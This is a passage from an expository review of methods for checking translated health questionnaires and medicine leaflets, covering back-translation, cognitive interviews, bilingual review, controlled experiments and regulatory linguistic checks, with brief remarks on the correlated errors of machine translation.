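With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, both translators get 5.5 percent of items wrong, which is more than half of each translator's errors. Their errors on an item may still differ, which would start a discussion, but if both misread an ambiguous English phrase in the same way, their versions will agree.

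Agreement also means little if one text derives from the other. Mohler and colleagues mention that the German team mistranslated a 1985 survey question about taking part in demonstrations. Austria reused the German text, including the mistake, so neither country's answers could be compared with those from the other countries. Comparing the German and Austrian questionnaires with each other would not have revealed the mistake.

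Language models may well have correlated errors, even when they come from different companies, because they learn from overlapping collections of web text. If a misleading translation of a phrase is common online, several models can learn it. Comparing two translations from the same model is probably a weaker check still, because randomness in the output can change the wording without changing how the model interprets the source. If that model also does the back-translation, it may turn the wrong word back into the original one, because it learned to associate the two in both directions.

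There is little direct evidence for this. In *Checking a machine's translation using back-translation*, a post on a translators' forum, a translator used five machine translators to put a software instruction into Afrikaans. The English "loop" meant to cycle through a list, but all five translated it as the Afrikaans word *loop*, which means to walk or run. The translator suspected that they had simply copied the English. One word in one language is weak evidence of how strongly the errors of current models correlate, but it does show that five matching outputs can be no more reliable than one.

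### What interviews can expose

Cognitive debriefing avoids many of these problems because patients read the translation itself. Its main statistical limit is the number of interviews. If a fraction *p* of readers misunderstand an item, the chance that *n* randomly chosen readers all understand it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a problem affects 10 percent of readers, the chance that eight interviews include at least one affected reader is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. The chance is 41 percent with five interviews and 79 percent with fifteen. A project would need 29 interviews to reach 95 percent. If a questionnaire contained ten items with problems like this, eight interviews would on average expose five or six of them.

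These figures are optimistic because they assume that a patient who misunderstands an item always reveals it. Many people say the question was clear when it wasn't. If only half of the misunderstandings come out, a problem that affects 10 percent of patients has a 5 percent chance of showing up in each interview, and the chance of seeing it in eight interviews falls to 0.34. The formula also assumes a random sample. Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016) warn that a well-translated question may work better for educated people than for less educated ones in the same language group. A team that interviews only university graduates could do thirty interviews without finding the problems that less educated patients have.

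Interviews are also much better at finding confusion than at finding a clear question about the wrong thing. A Spanish patient who reads the pain item without "worst" has no trouble understanding it. The interviewer will catch the error only if they have the concept definition at hand and notice that the patient is describing average pain. They would probably also miss the problem with the hexagon question unless they ask people how they arrived at the answer.

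### The case for abandoning back-translation

Colina and colleagues want researchers to drop back-translation in most if not all cases. They argue that it treats meaning as fixed in the text, so that a good translator carries it over intact. A reviewer who thinks this way will prefer the translation whose back-translation is closest to the original, which is often the more literal one. But readers interpret a sentence by the conventions of their own language. When an American host asks "Why don't you serve yourself more chicken?", it is usually an invitation. Translated word for word into some languages, it becomes a real question about whether the guest is ill or dislikes the food, even though the back-translation would match the original. Colina and colleagues accept that back-translation can catch errors in technical terms, such as the names of chemical compounds. For questionnaires, they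 prefer a functionalist approach, which judges a translation by whether it serves its purpose for its readers.

The examples show that back-translation can favor the worse of two versions. They don't show how often this happens or that the other steps fail to correct it. In the Brazilian case, patient complaints and statistical testing revealed the bad item. The ten steps also allow the project manager to accept a difference if there is a good reason for it.

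Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, puts more emphasis on who is translating. Coulthard argues that researchers developed back-translation with amateur translators whose English was imperfect, so it detects poor language skills rather than measuring translation quality. Expert translators don't need it, and it teaches clients to distrust them. To demonstrate this, Coulthard had two experts translate a questionnaire separately and then work toward a joint version. A back-translation of a preliminary draft revealed no problems that the two hadn't already discussed, and it missed many that they had discussed.

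That result is striking, but it comes from one questionnaire and two translators. A second demonstration, with a simpler procedure, failed to produce an acceptable translation because one translator was, in Coulthard's words, "either not expert or not professional". Coulthard takes this as further proof that expertise is essential. It also shows how hard it is for a project manager who can't read the language to find out which kind of translator they have hired. The argument depends on confidence in a particular kind of human expert, so it gives no reason to skip checks on machine translation.

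Tyupa defends back-translation as a way to start a conversation about what the translator meant, but not as a way to establish equivalence. No two people attach exactly the same meaning to a word, so a reviewer can't expect a perfect match. In one of the Ukrainian questionnaires, two back-translators rendered the translation of "Have you felt very restless?" using "significant anxiety" and "very concerned". The reviewer asked for a closer word, and the translator insisted that the Ukrainian was right. Tyupa thinks the reviewer and translator may have understood "restless" the same way, and that only the back-translators had chosen English words far from the original. The reviewer can check by asking what behavior the translator would call restless, and what might cause it, before demanding a change.

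This works well for false alarms, which then lead to a conversation and need not damage the text. It helps much less with hidden errors, because nobody has a reason to start the conversation when the back-translation matches the original. It also relies on a translator who can explain a choice. A model will explain its word choice if asked, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the word, so a person who knows both languages still has to judge the answer.

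### Matching checks to errors

Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend back-translation and advise assessing the translation directly. The simplest way is a bilingual review, in which someone compares the translation with the source. Harkness and colleagues describe a version used in the European Social Survey, where outside verifiers also check the text against the notes for translators, and the national teams respond to their comments. A bilingual reviewer can detect omissions, words that are too narrow and the wrong form of "you", but may misread an ambiguous source the same way the translators did. The manager also has to trust the reviewer's judgment. Back-translation became popular partly because it seemed to make that trust unnecessary, which Dept, whose company sells translation checks, calls "an illusory sense of control".

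Statistical comparison can detect problems that no one noticed when reading the translation. If people with the same overall level of a trait answer one item differently in two languages, the item may be faulty. Mohler and colleagues report an example from five surveys in four countries, where inconsistent translations of "fair" on a health scale produced different patterns of answers. These tests need many completed questionnaires, and some also need many items. They can't by themselves distinguish a bad translation from a real cultural difference.

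The table below follows from this reasoning about what each checker sees, and does not give measured detection rates.

| Type of error | Checks that could expose it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted word, such as "worst" | Bilingual review; a second translation that includes the word; back-translation by someone who has not seen the source | Fluency review; interviews without a concept definition |
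| Faulty grammar or a garbled phrase | Fluency review; bilingual review; interviews | Back-translation, if the back-translator repairs it |
| Word narrower than the English, such as *depressiv* | Bilingual review; interviews that ask what the word means | Back-translation; fluency review |
| Over-literal phrase, such as "o meu pensamento é claro" | Fluency review; interviews; statistical comparison | Back-translation |
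| Wrong or inconsistent form of "you" | Fluency review; bilingual review; interviews | Back-translation into English |
| Ambiguous source misread in the same way by both translators | Any comparison with a concept definition; back-translation, if the added detail survives | Comparing the two forward translations; fluency review |
| Correct translation that changes the task, such as the hexagon question | Review by someone who knows the item's purpose; statistical comparison | Back-translation; fluency review; interviews that test only comprehension |
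| Answer options with uneven steps | Bilingual review; interviews that ask patients to rank the options; statistical comparison | Fluency review; back-translation, if the English words match |

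## Controlled experiments on human translation methods

To test a translation method fairly, researchers need to give comparable readers at least two translations of the same questionnaire, made by different methods. Few have done this, although *A review of guidelines for cross-cultural adaptation of questionnaires* counted 31 sets of guidelines and found no consensus on method. Three experiments, on French, Swedish and German translations, compared the wording and the answers people gave.

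### Four French versions of one questionnaire

The Health Education Impact Questionnaire measures what patients gain from programs that teach them to manage a chronic illness. It has 40 items in eight domains. Patients answer each item from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (4), and the score for a domain is the average of its items. In the experiment by Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, two translators each wrote a French translation, and the two texts became one merged translation. The researchers then compared four versions:

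- the merged translation, unchanged
- the merged translation as revised by an expert committee
- the merged translation as revised by one person who had two back-translations
- the merged translation as revised by a committee that had the two back-translations

The last version follows the usual guidelines, including those by Beaton and Guillemin, who both co-authored the experiment. *Adaptation et validation d’un questionnaire de mesure d’impact de l’éducation thérapeutique* (Epstein, 2013), a medical thesis on the same four versions, describes the committees. Each had at least one member of the research team, one of the translators, a linguist, a patient, a clinician and a specialist in patient education, and nobody could sit on more than one committee.

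Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the English, line by line, and ranked the two committee versions best (P = 0.0026). The results did not show which of those two was better, so back-translation seems to have added little when a committee was also used. The comparison is less fair to back-translation without a committee, because one person did that revision and some of the committees' advantage may come from having more people. Still, Beaton and Guillemin had recommended back-translation, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

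The bilingual judges' comments pointed to five types of error: style, intensity, frequency or time frame, breadth, and meaning. Epstein gives examples of most of them. The merged translation of "My health problems make me very dissatisfied with my life" meant "My health problems spoil my life", which is simpler but differs in intensity. "I am doing interesting things in my life" became "In general, I do interesting things in my life", which changes the time frame. The translation of "I often feel angry when I think about my health" left out "often". In "I confidently give healthcare professionals the information they need to help me", the English refers to confidence in oneself, but the French could be read as trust in others. An error of breadth makes an item cover more or less than it should, as when the Slovak question about burglaries left out flats.

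A final committee of eight then voted on every item to choose a version for use in France. The version made by a committee without back-translation was best, or tied for best, on 27 of the 40 items, compared with 18 for the version that followed the guidelines. The reviewers still considered three items in the winning version potentially problematic, including the one without "often", a wording that six of the eight members of the final committee had preferred to the alternatives.

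### What it means for two versions to measure alike

The researchers also randomly assigned the versions to 1,168 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 2,368 with chronic kidney failure and 538 with diabetes. They wanted to know whether the versions had measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the underlying trait in the same way in each. The usual statistical model treats the answer to an item as a straight line plus random error:

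answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

For the item about anger, the trait is distress about one's health. The intercept is the average answer when the trait is at zero, and the loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. Two versions have metric invariance if their loadings are the same, and scalar invariance if their intercepts are the same too.

Suppose the average answer to the English item is 1 + 1 × distress. Without "often", people who are angry only now and then can also agree, so the French answers might be half a point higher at every level of distress. Alternatively, occasional anger might depend less on distress, so that the answers rise more slowly. These are invented figures for the three cases:

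| Distress | English item | French item, higher intercept | French item, lower loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

A program that reduces distress from 2 to 0 lowers answers by 2 points in both the English version and the French version with the higher intercept, so researchers could compare changes between the languages, but not levels. In the version with the lower loading, the same program would look half as effective.

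To test for invariance, statisticians force the loadings and intercepts to be equal across versions and check how much worse the model then fits the data. When Epstein and colleagues did this with the four French versions, the fit index dropped by no more than 0.01, which they counted as full invariance. By this test, the committees' better wording made no difference to the measurement.

The comparison with the English original gave worse results. The loadings matched, but forcing the intercepts to be equal worsened the fit index by at least 0.022 for all four versions, including the one made by the recommended process. A French patient and an English-speaking patient with the same score may therefore have different levels of the trait.

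The cause may be cultural, but it may also be the answer options. The selected French version has "plutôt d'accord" (rather agree) where the English has "agree", and Epstein notes that the English options are more clear-cut. Invariance tests are not very good at detecting this kind of fault, because they detect only the items that shift differently from the rest. If softer options raise the answers to all the items by similar amounts, the model will estimate that the French patients have more of the trait.

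Random assignment solves this problem for the French versions because the groups should have the same average level of the trait. But comparing the groups can reveal only the effects of wording that differs between the versions. All four versions came from the same merged translation, and the final committee found six of the 40 items identical or equivalent in every version.

### Two Swedish versions and what patients preferred

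Two independent groups translated the 30-item Rheumatoid Arthritis Quality of Life questionnaire into Swedish. One used forward and back-translation, and the other used the dual-panel method, which involves a bilingual panel and a lay panel. Hagell, Hedin and colleagues (2010) compared the two versions in *Effects of Method of Translation of Patient-Reported Health Outcome Questionnaires*. Seven items were identical in both versions, which left 23 for people to judge.

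A group of 23 bilingual Swedes showed no clear preference (P = 0.196). Fifty patients and two lay panels with 11 members in all preferred the dual-panel wording (P < 0.0001). *Evaluation of Alternative Methods of Translating Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (McKenna, Hagell and colleagues, 2009), a conference abstract on the same experiment, reports that the patients saw the items in pairs without knowing which method had produced each one.

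The patients judged the Swedish on its own, much as in a fluency review, so their preference is evidence of natural wording, not of accuracy. The dual-panel version also had an advantage because a lay panel had already worked on its wording, and Hedin, McKenna and Meads (2006) report in *The Rheumatoid Arthritis Quality of Life (RAQoL) for Sweden* that they had also interviewed 15 patients about it. These three had produced the dual-panel version and later helped compare it with the other translation, and Hagell and McKenna had argued for the dual-panel method in the paper with Swaine-Verdier and colleagues. Blinding protected the patients' ratings from any resulting bias, but an independent replication would still be useful.

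For the statistical comparison, 200 patients received the two versions by post, two weeks apart and in random order. About three quarters replied. Patients left 6.9 percent of the items blank in the back-translated version and 5.6 percent in the dual-panel version. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about 0.4 of an item per questionnaire. Reliability was 0.92 for both versions.

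The average score was 10.2 for the back-translated version and 11.3 for the dual-panel version, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.151). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the P value, runs from about −0.4 to 2.6 points. Its upper end is roughly a third of the standard deviation of 7.5, so the experiment does not rule out a modest real difference.

Patients with the same overall level answered five items differently in the two versions. Scott, Fayers and colleagues call this differential item functioning in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*. The five differences canceled out, so they did not affect the estimates of how ill each patient was. This is reassuring for researchers who use the total score, but it does not help those who analyze one of the five items separately.

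The experiment has not settled which method projects should use. *Cultural adaptation of the Work Disability Functional Assessment Battery (WD-FAB) into German* cites the preference for dual-panel wording but describes using panels for every item as too slow and expensive, so the project combined the two methods.

### How 29 problems fared in German

In the third experiment, Behr and Michael Braun followed individual problems through the process. They used English questions from the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running project that asks people in many countries about subjects such as inequality and the environment. Behr (2022) published the data in *Back translation vs. team translation approach*.

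The team approach and back-translation started from the same initial German translations, in which the researchers identified 29 issues, including mistranslations and awkward wording. In the team approach, translators and survey specialists discuss two independent translations and agree on a text. None of the 29 issues remained in the team's final version, while 22 remained after back-translation and correction.

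A lecture by Behr (2023), in *Fragebogenübersetzungen in der Sozialforschung*, shows how a team can improve on both of its initial translations. The English item asked how often people "find yourself thinking about work" in their free time. One German translator wrote the equivalent of "catch yourself thinking about your work", which sounds like a bad habit. The other wrote "cannot switch off", which is a stronger complaint. The final text asks how often people think about their "berufliche Arbeit", meaning the work they do for a living. A reviewer who had only an English back-translation of the first version would probably have seen nothing to correct.

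Behr and Hanke's plan for the experiment gave back-translation a reasonable chance. The back-translators were to translate without improving anything, and a panel experienced in international surveys was to compare the English texts. But the plan used the simplest form of back-translation, without the second forward translation, reconciliation and patient interviews included in the ten steps. Behr and Hanke also wrote that they would ideally like to spread the team method. They warned that the translators and reviewers in an experiment may affect the results more than the method does, a problem that also applies to the French and Swedish results.

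Behr and Braun tested whether the remaining issues affected people's answers by putting 15 items into an online survey of 972 people in Germany in November 2020. Each person saw a randomly chosen translation of each item. For five items, answers differed significantly between translations. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 15 tests, so the wording probably affected the answers to some of these items. Only one difference was clearly due to an error that had survived back-translation.

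The other ten items may still have differed a little. With about 486 people per version, the survey had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations and would often have missed smaller ones.

The survey also asked some people what they had been thinking of when they answered. One question was about pollution and extreme weather in the "neighbourhood". When the German word was "Nachbarschaft", 8 percent mentioned their neighbors, and when it was "Wohngegend" (the area where you live), nobody did. Yet the average answers were about the same. Most people probably understood from the list of hazards what sort of area the question meant.

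The average answers again matched for another item, about limiting immigration to protect "our national way of life". One translation said "culture" and made more people think of language and basic values. The other said "way of living" and drew more replies that did not address the phrase's meaning, many of them complaints about immigration. People who gave either kind of reply tended to be more hostile to immigration, so the averages may have matched only because the two effects canceled out.

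### Do wording errors leave scores unharmed?

In all three experiments, people who read the translations saw differences that barely affected the scores. Many wording errors may be harmless because patients work out what a question means, or the errors may do harm that the statistics cannot detect.

There is good evidence that many translation errors are harmless, at least for average scores. The French experiment randomly assigned more than 4,000 patients to different versions, so it would very likely have detected a large effect on the averages. Averaging across items also dilutes errors, so an extra half point on the item without "often" would raise the score for its six-item domain by only 0.08.

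Other results from the French project show that the statistics can miss problems in a translation. Among the 1,184 patients who answered the selected version, all three problem items had standardized loadings well above the required 0.4. The item without "often" had a loading of 0.776, and the two in which confidence had turned into something more like trust had loadings of 0.727 and 0.666. The lowest loading, 0.460, was for a different item, about knowing which devices could make life easier. That loading fell to 0.340 among patients with a kidney transplant, perhaps because they thought of dialysis machines and decided that the item no longer applied to them.

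A high loading shows that scores on an item rise and fall with scores on the others in its domain. People who are often angry about their health are presumably also more likely to be angry about it at all, so the item can lose a word and still load highly. The Spanish pain question without "worst" would probably load highly too, since people with severe peaks of pain tend to have more pain in general.

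None of the three experiments tested whether treatment changes scores equally on each version, which is what matters most in a trial. The French questionnaire is meant to measure patients before and after an education program, but the patients in the experiment did not have to be attending one. A program might get someone doing more interesting things this month without changing what they do "in general". The French item would then understate the benefit, even if both wordings gave the same average in a single survey.

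The harmless reading is fairly well supported for average scores on long questionnaires when competent translators have made all the versions. Support is much weaker for single items and for changes over time, and the intercepts did not match in French, which is a reason for caution when comparing score levels across languages. The experiments also provide little evidence about serious mistakes, such as a missing "not", or about machine translations, whose errors may differ in kind.

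### Instructions with one right reading

The French questionnaire told patients that there were no right or wrong answers and that they should choose whichever suited them best. The dose on a medicine label, however, can be followed correctly or incorrectly. If the label's instruction is to take 2 tablets and a bad translation leads half the patients to take 1 and the other half to take 3, every patient takes the wrong dose even though the average is still 2.

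A dose also lacks most of the protection a questionnaire has against translation errors. A label may state the dose only once, so no other items reduce the effect of a mistake. Context helps less too, because a patient who reads "3 tablets" may have no way to guess that it should say 2.

Researchers therefore need to count how many people misunderstand an instruction, and average answers are a poor guide to that number. If a poorly translated word misleads 2 percent of readers, and each of them answers a questionnaire item one point too high, the average rises by 0.02, which none of these experiments could have detected. On the label of a medicine that 100,000 people take, the same word would lead 2,000 of them to take the wrong dose.

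## Records from completed translation projects

A project that follows the ten steps leaves a written record of what each check found and what the team changed. These records cover many more languages than the three experiments and come from ordinary projects, but they have no comparison group. If a team rewrote six items after a back-translation, nobody can tell from the record whether patients would have misread those items, or whether a bilingual reader would have found the same problems without the back-translation.

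### One back-translation, several reviewers

The European Quality of Life Survey is a non-clinical questionnaire about living conditions in 34 countries. GfK EU3C, which coordinated the 2011–2012 round, documented the translation in detail in its *3rd European Quality of Life Survey Translation report*. Two local translators worked separately on each new question, a local manager merged their versions, and an outside agency translated the result back into English. The coordinators hid and locked the spreadsheet columns containing the English original so the back-translators couldn't see it. About half the items came from earlier rounds, and of these the agency back-translated only the ones that had changed.

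In 2017, Behr used these records to test the back-translation review. Additional reviewers repeated the official comparison between the original and the back-translations and did not consistently find the same flaws. Behr also compared the official results with checks by native speakers, who read the translations directly. Back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

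The reviewers disagreed even though they all compared the same English texts, so whether anyone investigated a difference depended partly on who was reading. A second reviewer would probably catch more of the visible errors but would also raise more false alarms, and couldn't catch errors that leave no trace in the English. An alarm counts as false if the native speakers saw nothing wrong with the translation, but native speakers can also miss errors. In the French experiment, most of a committee preferred a sentence that had lost the word "often".

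Some faults lie outside the wording. One question in the survey mentioned a sum of money for facing an emergency, which was 10 euros in Serbia and 15 in Montenegro. GfK EU3C reports that the local teams thought these amounts far too low and replaced them with 60 percent of the average monthly income, or about 200 and 250 euros. A back-translation would not have revealed the problem, because "10 euros" would have come back as "10 euros".

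### What recent reviews changed

In clinical projects, the back-translation review usually leads to a few changes. *Danish translation and pilot testing* (2018) describes a 26-item EORTC questionnaire for testicular cancer. The two forward translators agreed fully on 8 items, used different words with the same meaning for 16, and differed slightly in meaning on 2. One item had a different meaning in the back-translations.

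*Questionnaires on Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* gives the same kind of count for a translation into French. The forward translators worded 148 of 201 expressions differently, but the team had to settle a difference in meaning for only two. In one, the English called using AI for education "valuable". One translator wrote that it was useful, and the other wrote *valorisant*, which suggests that it makes people feel good about themselves. The back-translation led to six more changes, including one to a sentence about having studied medical apps, which became a sentence about having used them.

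These counts don't show how much back-translation adds to the steps before it. *Challenges in a six-phase process of questionnaire adaptation* (2019), on a French palliative care questionnaire, is more helpful because it tracks where each doubt first arose. Both back-translations differed from the English on four items and four answer options. Three of the items ("shortness of breath", "poor mobility" and "problems addressed") had already looked doubtful at the forward translation, leaving "dry mouth" as the only new one. The problems with answer options, such as "overwhelmingly" and "hardly", may have been more valuable to find, since an answer option usually applies to several items.

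Counts of flagged items can also make one problem look like many. In *Linguistic, Content and Face Validity of the Swedish Version* (2024), a Swedish committee raised 21 questions with the developer of three related questionnaires for people with spina bifida. Fifteen of those questions involved a single English word, "bother". The same word caused trouble in Arabic, where the translators in *The Institute for Medical Technology Assessment Productivity Cost Questionnaire (iPCQ)* (2021) had to replace "bothered" in three questions with a word for "annoyed". Their back-translation also rendered "work" as "work task", so the committee deleted the extra word from the Arabic. Additions like this are among the easiest errors to see in a back-translation.

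### Sorting the comments

Reviewers have had little published advice on which differences to pursue. In *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) drew on recent reports that EORTC's Translation Unit had reviewed. They proposed that reviewers look at two aspects of each item: the underlying issue, which is the problem the item measures, and the structure, which is how the item is built in language and form.

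*Spanish Translation, Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Person‐Centred Practice Inventory‐Care (PCPI‐C)* (2026) describes a translation that changed the underlying issue. The back-translation had "family environment" where the original had "home environment", and the original's author asked for the broader meaning to be restored. Someone who lives alone has a home environment but perhaps no family in it. In the Arabic project, by contrast, "did you use" came back as "have you used", a difference in structure that the translators could safely leave alone.

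Reviewers can't always accept structural differences between a translation and its original. *Reviewing Translated Scales* (Bennett, 2022) gives the example of "how much of a problem has this been for you?", which became "how many times has this been a problem for you?" in Portuguese. Both questions are about the same problem, but patients answering in Portuguese have to count episodes instead of judging how bad it was. Someone with one terrible week would therefore score lower than someone with a mild daily nuisance, reversing their order on the original scale.

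Kulis and colleagues offered the framework to get reviewers to start sharing their experience. Given the inconsistency Behr found, a good test would be whether two reviewers who use the framework flag the same items more often than two who don't.

### How translators understand the job

Some of the variation starts with the back-translators. Bundgaard and Nisbeth Brøgger studied 18 discussions about medical back-translation, posted on two online forums for translators between 2003 and 2016. Contributors generally knew that the purpose was quality control, and some explained in detail how back-translation fits into adapting a research questionnaire, but they were less clear about how to do it. In a forum poll on back-translation in any field, half of the 1,301 translators who answered had been asked to do it at some point. The study covers only people who post on forums, who may be more confused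 or more curious than their colleagues.

Bennett, who collected examples over 14 years of back-translating from Portuguese, describes a back-translation that hid an error. A training document for medical professionals mentioned the "onset" of a disease. The Portuguese translator used *surgimento*, which means "appearance" and is not the medical term. The back-translator understood the intended meaning and wrote "onset", so the two English texts matched. An external reviewer who specialized in clinical medicine but did not know Portuguese then proposed *aparecimento*, a near-synonym that is not the medical term either. The correct word was *início*. Bennett thinks that medical staff would have understood all three words, so the error was harmless, but neither the back-translation nor the expert review corrected it.

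Better instructions for back-translators would help. In instructions that Bennett quotes, the large contract research company ICON tells back-translators that the English need not be polished and asks them to add a note about any error they notice. Such a note would have alerted the reviewer to *surgimento* even though the English looked perfect.

Many academic teams also make little use of professional translators. The Danish cancer questionnaire, for example, was translated by two native speakers with academic experience in translating English texts. These records can seldom be used to compare amateur and professional translators.

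### What readers found after the translators had finished

Cognitive debriefing comes late in the process, so it leads to changes in a text that the translators and reviewers have already accepted. In *Translation and psychometric assessment of the mastectomy module of the BREAST-Q questionnaire* (2024), the developers' team gave final approval to the Yoruba version before five patients in Nigeria read it. *Portuguese translation, cultural adaptation, and validation of the Person-Centered Practice Inventory* (2025) reports interviews with seven people.

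Hewlett, Nicklin and colleagues report the most careful interviews in *Translating Patient Reported Outcome Measures*. In 2012 and 2013, they asked 60 people with rheumatoid arthritis, ten in each of six countries, to think aloud while filling in questionnaires that were already in use. The questionnaires were the RAID, which has seven items on the impact of the disease, and the BRAF scales, which have 23 items on fatigue. The researchers recorded and transcribed every interview.

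| Questionnaire | Readers | What caused trouble | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptions of AI, French | 38 health care students | 53 of 201 expressions, including one that meant "AI-enabled worktops" | Reworded them; "worktops" became "workflows" |
| BREAST-Q, Yoruba | 5 patients | Phrases such as "feeling normal" and "feeling sexually attractive in your clothes" | Refined the wording as patients suggested |
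| Person-centered care, Portuguese | 7 people | Items that readers interpreted in different ways | Changed the wording |
| RAID, Dutch | 10 patients | "Physical well-being", with an added note to ignore pain, inflammation and fatigue. One patient took this to mean "as if you do not have RA" | Removed the note |
| RAID, Spanish | 10 patients | *Afrontar*, for "cope": "You need a degree to understand that!" | Tested one new version, then drafted another |
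| BRAF, Dutch | 10 patients | A coping scale on which 10 is the best score: "I can handle it well, I put a 3" | Drafted a version with the ends reversed |

The French team changed 53 expressions after the students' comments and only six after the back-translation. These counts don't show how much better the students were at finding errors, because there were 38 students, they commented on clarity as well as meaning, and a health professional had changed some of the wording just before they saw it. Most of the 53 changes were minor, but the "worktops" sentence had passed the back-translation review. *Plan de travail* can mean a work plan as well as a kitchen counter, so the back-translator may well have written something close enough to "workflow".

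Interviews also reveal faults in the original questionnaire, which translators cannot repair. One such fault probably caused the Dutch patients' trouble with the coping scale. A high number meant that things were worse on the two scales before it, but the coping scale ran in the opposite direction, as British patients had recommended when the questionnaire was new. Poepsel, Hadjidemetriou and colleagues, in *Exploration of the Utility of Linguistic Validation Cognitive Debriefing Interviews* (2025), asked 105 patients in 21 languages whether a lung questionnaire left out anything important. Twenty-four mentioned something, most often sleep, daily activities or wheezing.

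The readers in these projects were mostly well educated. The Portuguese participants had all had at least 12 years of schooling, and more than 70 percent of those interviewed by Hewlett and colleagues had a degree or professional qualification. This probably hides problems that less educated readers would have. When the researchers showed five new patients the Spanish coping item alongside a more colloquial version, the more educated patients understood both, but the less educated ones struggled with *sobrellevar* and *lidiar*, two verbs from the original translation.

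### A full protocol against a simplified one

Hewlett and colleagues chose these two questionnaires because they had been translated by different procedures. A professional company had translated the BRAF scales under the full ISPOR protocol, with concept definitions, qualified translators and harmonization meetings to resolve differences between translations. Draft translations of "embarrassed", for example, included words for "ashamed", "awkward" and "bewildered". Rheumatologists and bilingual lay people had translated the RAID under a simpler protocol that still included forward and back-translation.

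The researchers called an item problematic if more than four of the ten patients in a country had the same difficulty with it. They found 1 such item among 115 for the BRAF scales (23 items in five languages), or 0.9 percent, and 2 among 42 for the RAID (seven items in six languages), or 4.8 percent. They concluded that both protocols were acceptable but the full one might be preferable. Because they had developed the questionnaires, they thought they were more likely to be biased toward the simplified protocol.

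The comparison is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The 42 RAID items include the English originals. Without them, the RAID has 2 problems in 35 items, or 5.7 percent. If three problems fell at random on the 150 translated items, at least two would land on the RAID about 14 percent of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference. One of the two RAID problems also misses the researchers' cutoff, since exactly four Dutch patients found the added note confusing. The only BRAF problem may not be a translation error.

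A different cutoff changes the counts a good deal. Johnson, Gauthier and Whyte, in *Reporting and Interpretation of Cognitive Debriefing Results* (2026), searched conference abstracts for the standards that researchers apply to debriefing. Few of the abstracts reported results as numbers, and cutoffs were rare and inconsistent. One cutoff required at least 80 percent of participants to understand an item, so an item fails if three of ten patients misunderstand it. If each comprehension problem that Hewlett and colleagues list for an item came from a different patient, about 7 of the 115 BRAF items (6 percent) and 6 of the 35 translated RAID items (17 percent) would fail. The full protocol still does better, and the comparison now rests on more than three cases. But the questionnaires differ in subject and length, and the RAID asks about broad ideas such as well-being, which may be harder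 to translate under any protocol.

The most troubling result concerns a check already in both protocols, in which five patients in each country tried out the translation before its release. Nobody recorded or formally analyzed those sessions. In the later interviews, six of ten Spanish patients found the coping item confusing. If 60 percent of all Spanish patients would, the chance that none of the first five did is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. Even if the true share were 40 percent, the chance would be only 8 percent. So the small number of patients probably doesn't fully explain why the problem went uncorrected. More likely, some of the five had trouble and didn't mention it, or mentioned it and nobody acted on it. Hewlett and colleagues suggest that formal cognitive interviews should perhaps replace the usual debriefing.

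### The errors nobody recorded

Published records are a selected sample of translation projects. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues found in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research* that researchers often fail to document how they translated a questionnaire. Bennett notes that nobody knows how often projects carry out all ten steps. Teams also have an interest in presenting their own translation as a success, so a report of only minor adjustments is hard to interpret.

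A record may also show no problems because the checking was limited. In *French Adaptation and Validation of the International Outcome Inventory on Hearing Aids* (2025), an expert panel rated the clarity of seven items, with a median of 4 out of 4. The team therefore decided not to test the wording with lay readers and kept the French text of 2002. The items may be clear to people with hearing aids, but the experts' ratings don't establish that.

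Two independent reviews of the same translation would allow a rough estimate of how many errors both had missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 real errors, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, there are about 12 in total. The two have found 10 between them, so about 2 remain. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which is plainly false of back-translation. A word like *depressiv*, which comes back as "depressed" every time, would be on neither list, so the estimate would be too low.

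## Audits and reader tests of medicine labels and leaflets

Instructions for taking a medicine have a correct reading, so researchers can mark a reader's answer right or wrong. European regulators have based a reader test on this principle. The test is stricter than the interviews questionnaire translators use. But companies normally run it in only one language, and a reviewer checks the translations instead.

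### One review for each translation

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the European Union can apply for a single authorization through the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its application includes a technical summary for health professionals, the text of the packaging, and the package leaflet for patients. EMA's *The linguistic review process of product information in the centralised procedure* (2025) sets out who checks the wording and when.

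For the first 210 days, everyone works on the English text. EMA reviews it early on, then asks national experts, patient organizations and its own medical writers for comments, and checks it again when the scientific committee gives its opinion. The company must submit the translations five days after the opinion, so EMA strongly advises starting on them well before then. There are up to 25 translations, covering the other official EU languages plus Icelandic and Norwegian.

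One member state reviews each translation within two weeks. The company then has six days to make corrections, and EMA checks that the company has followed the reviewers' comments. The European Commission consults the member states again before it decides, but in principle only on legal and public health matters. EMA describes the process as based on "a single linguistic check".

A reviewer who compares the translation with the English should notice a wrong dose or a missing "not". But the check has no pass mark, and nobody repeats it to find what the first reviewer missed. When Behr had several people repeat a back-translation review, they did not consistently find the same flaws, and reviewers of leaflets may well differ too.

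EMA arranges no linguistic review for the most minor changes to an authorization and makes the company responsible for the translations. When a company makes the same change to several medicines at once, the reviewers check the translations for one of them, and the company copies the corrections to the rest. Makers of generic medicines are expected to follow the approved translations of the original product. Reusing translations keeps the leaflets consistent but can spread a mistake, as happened when Austria reused a mistranslated German survey question.

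### Twenty readers and a pass mark

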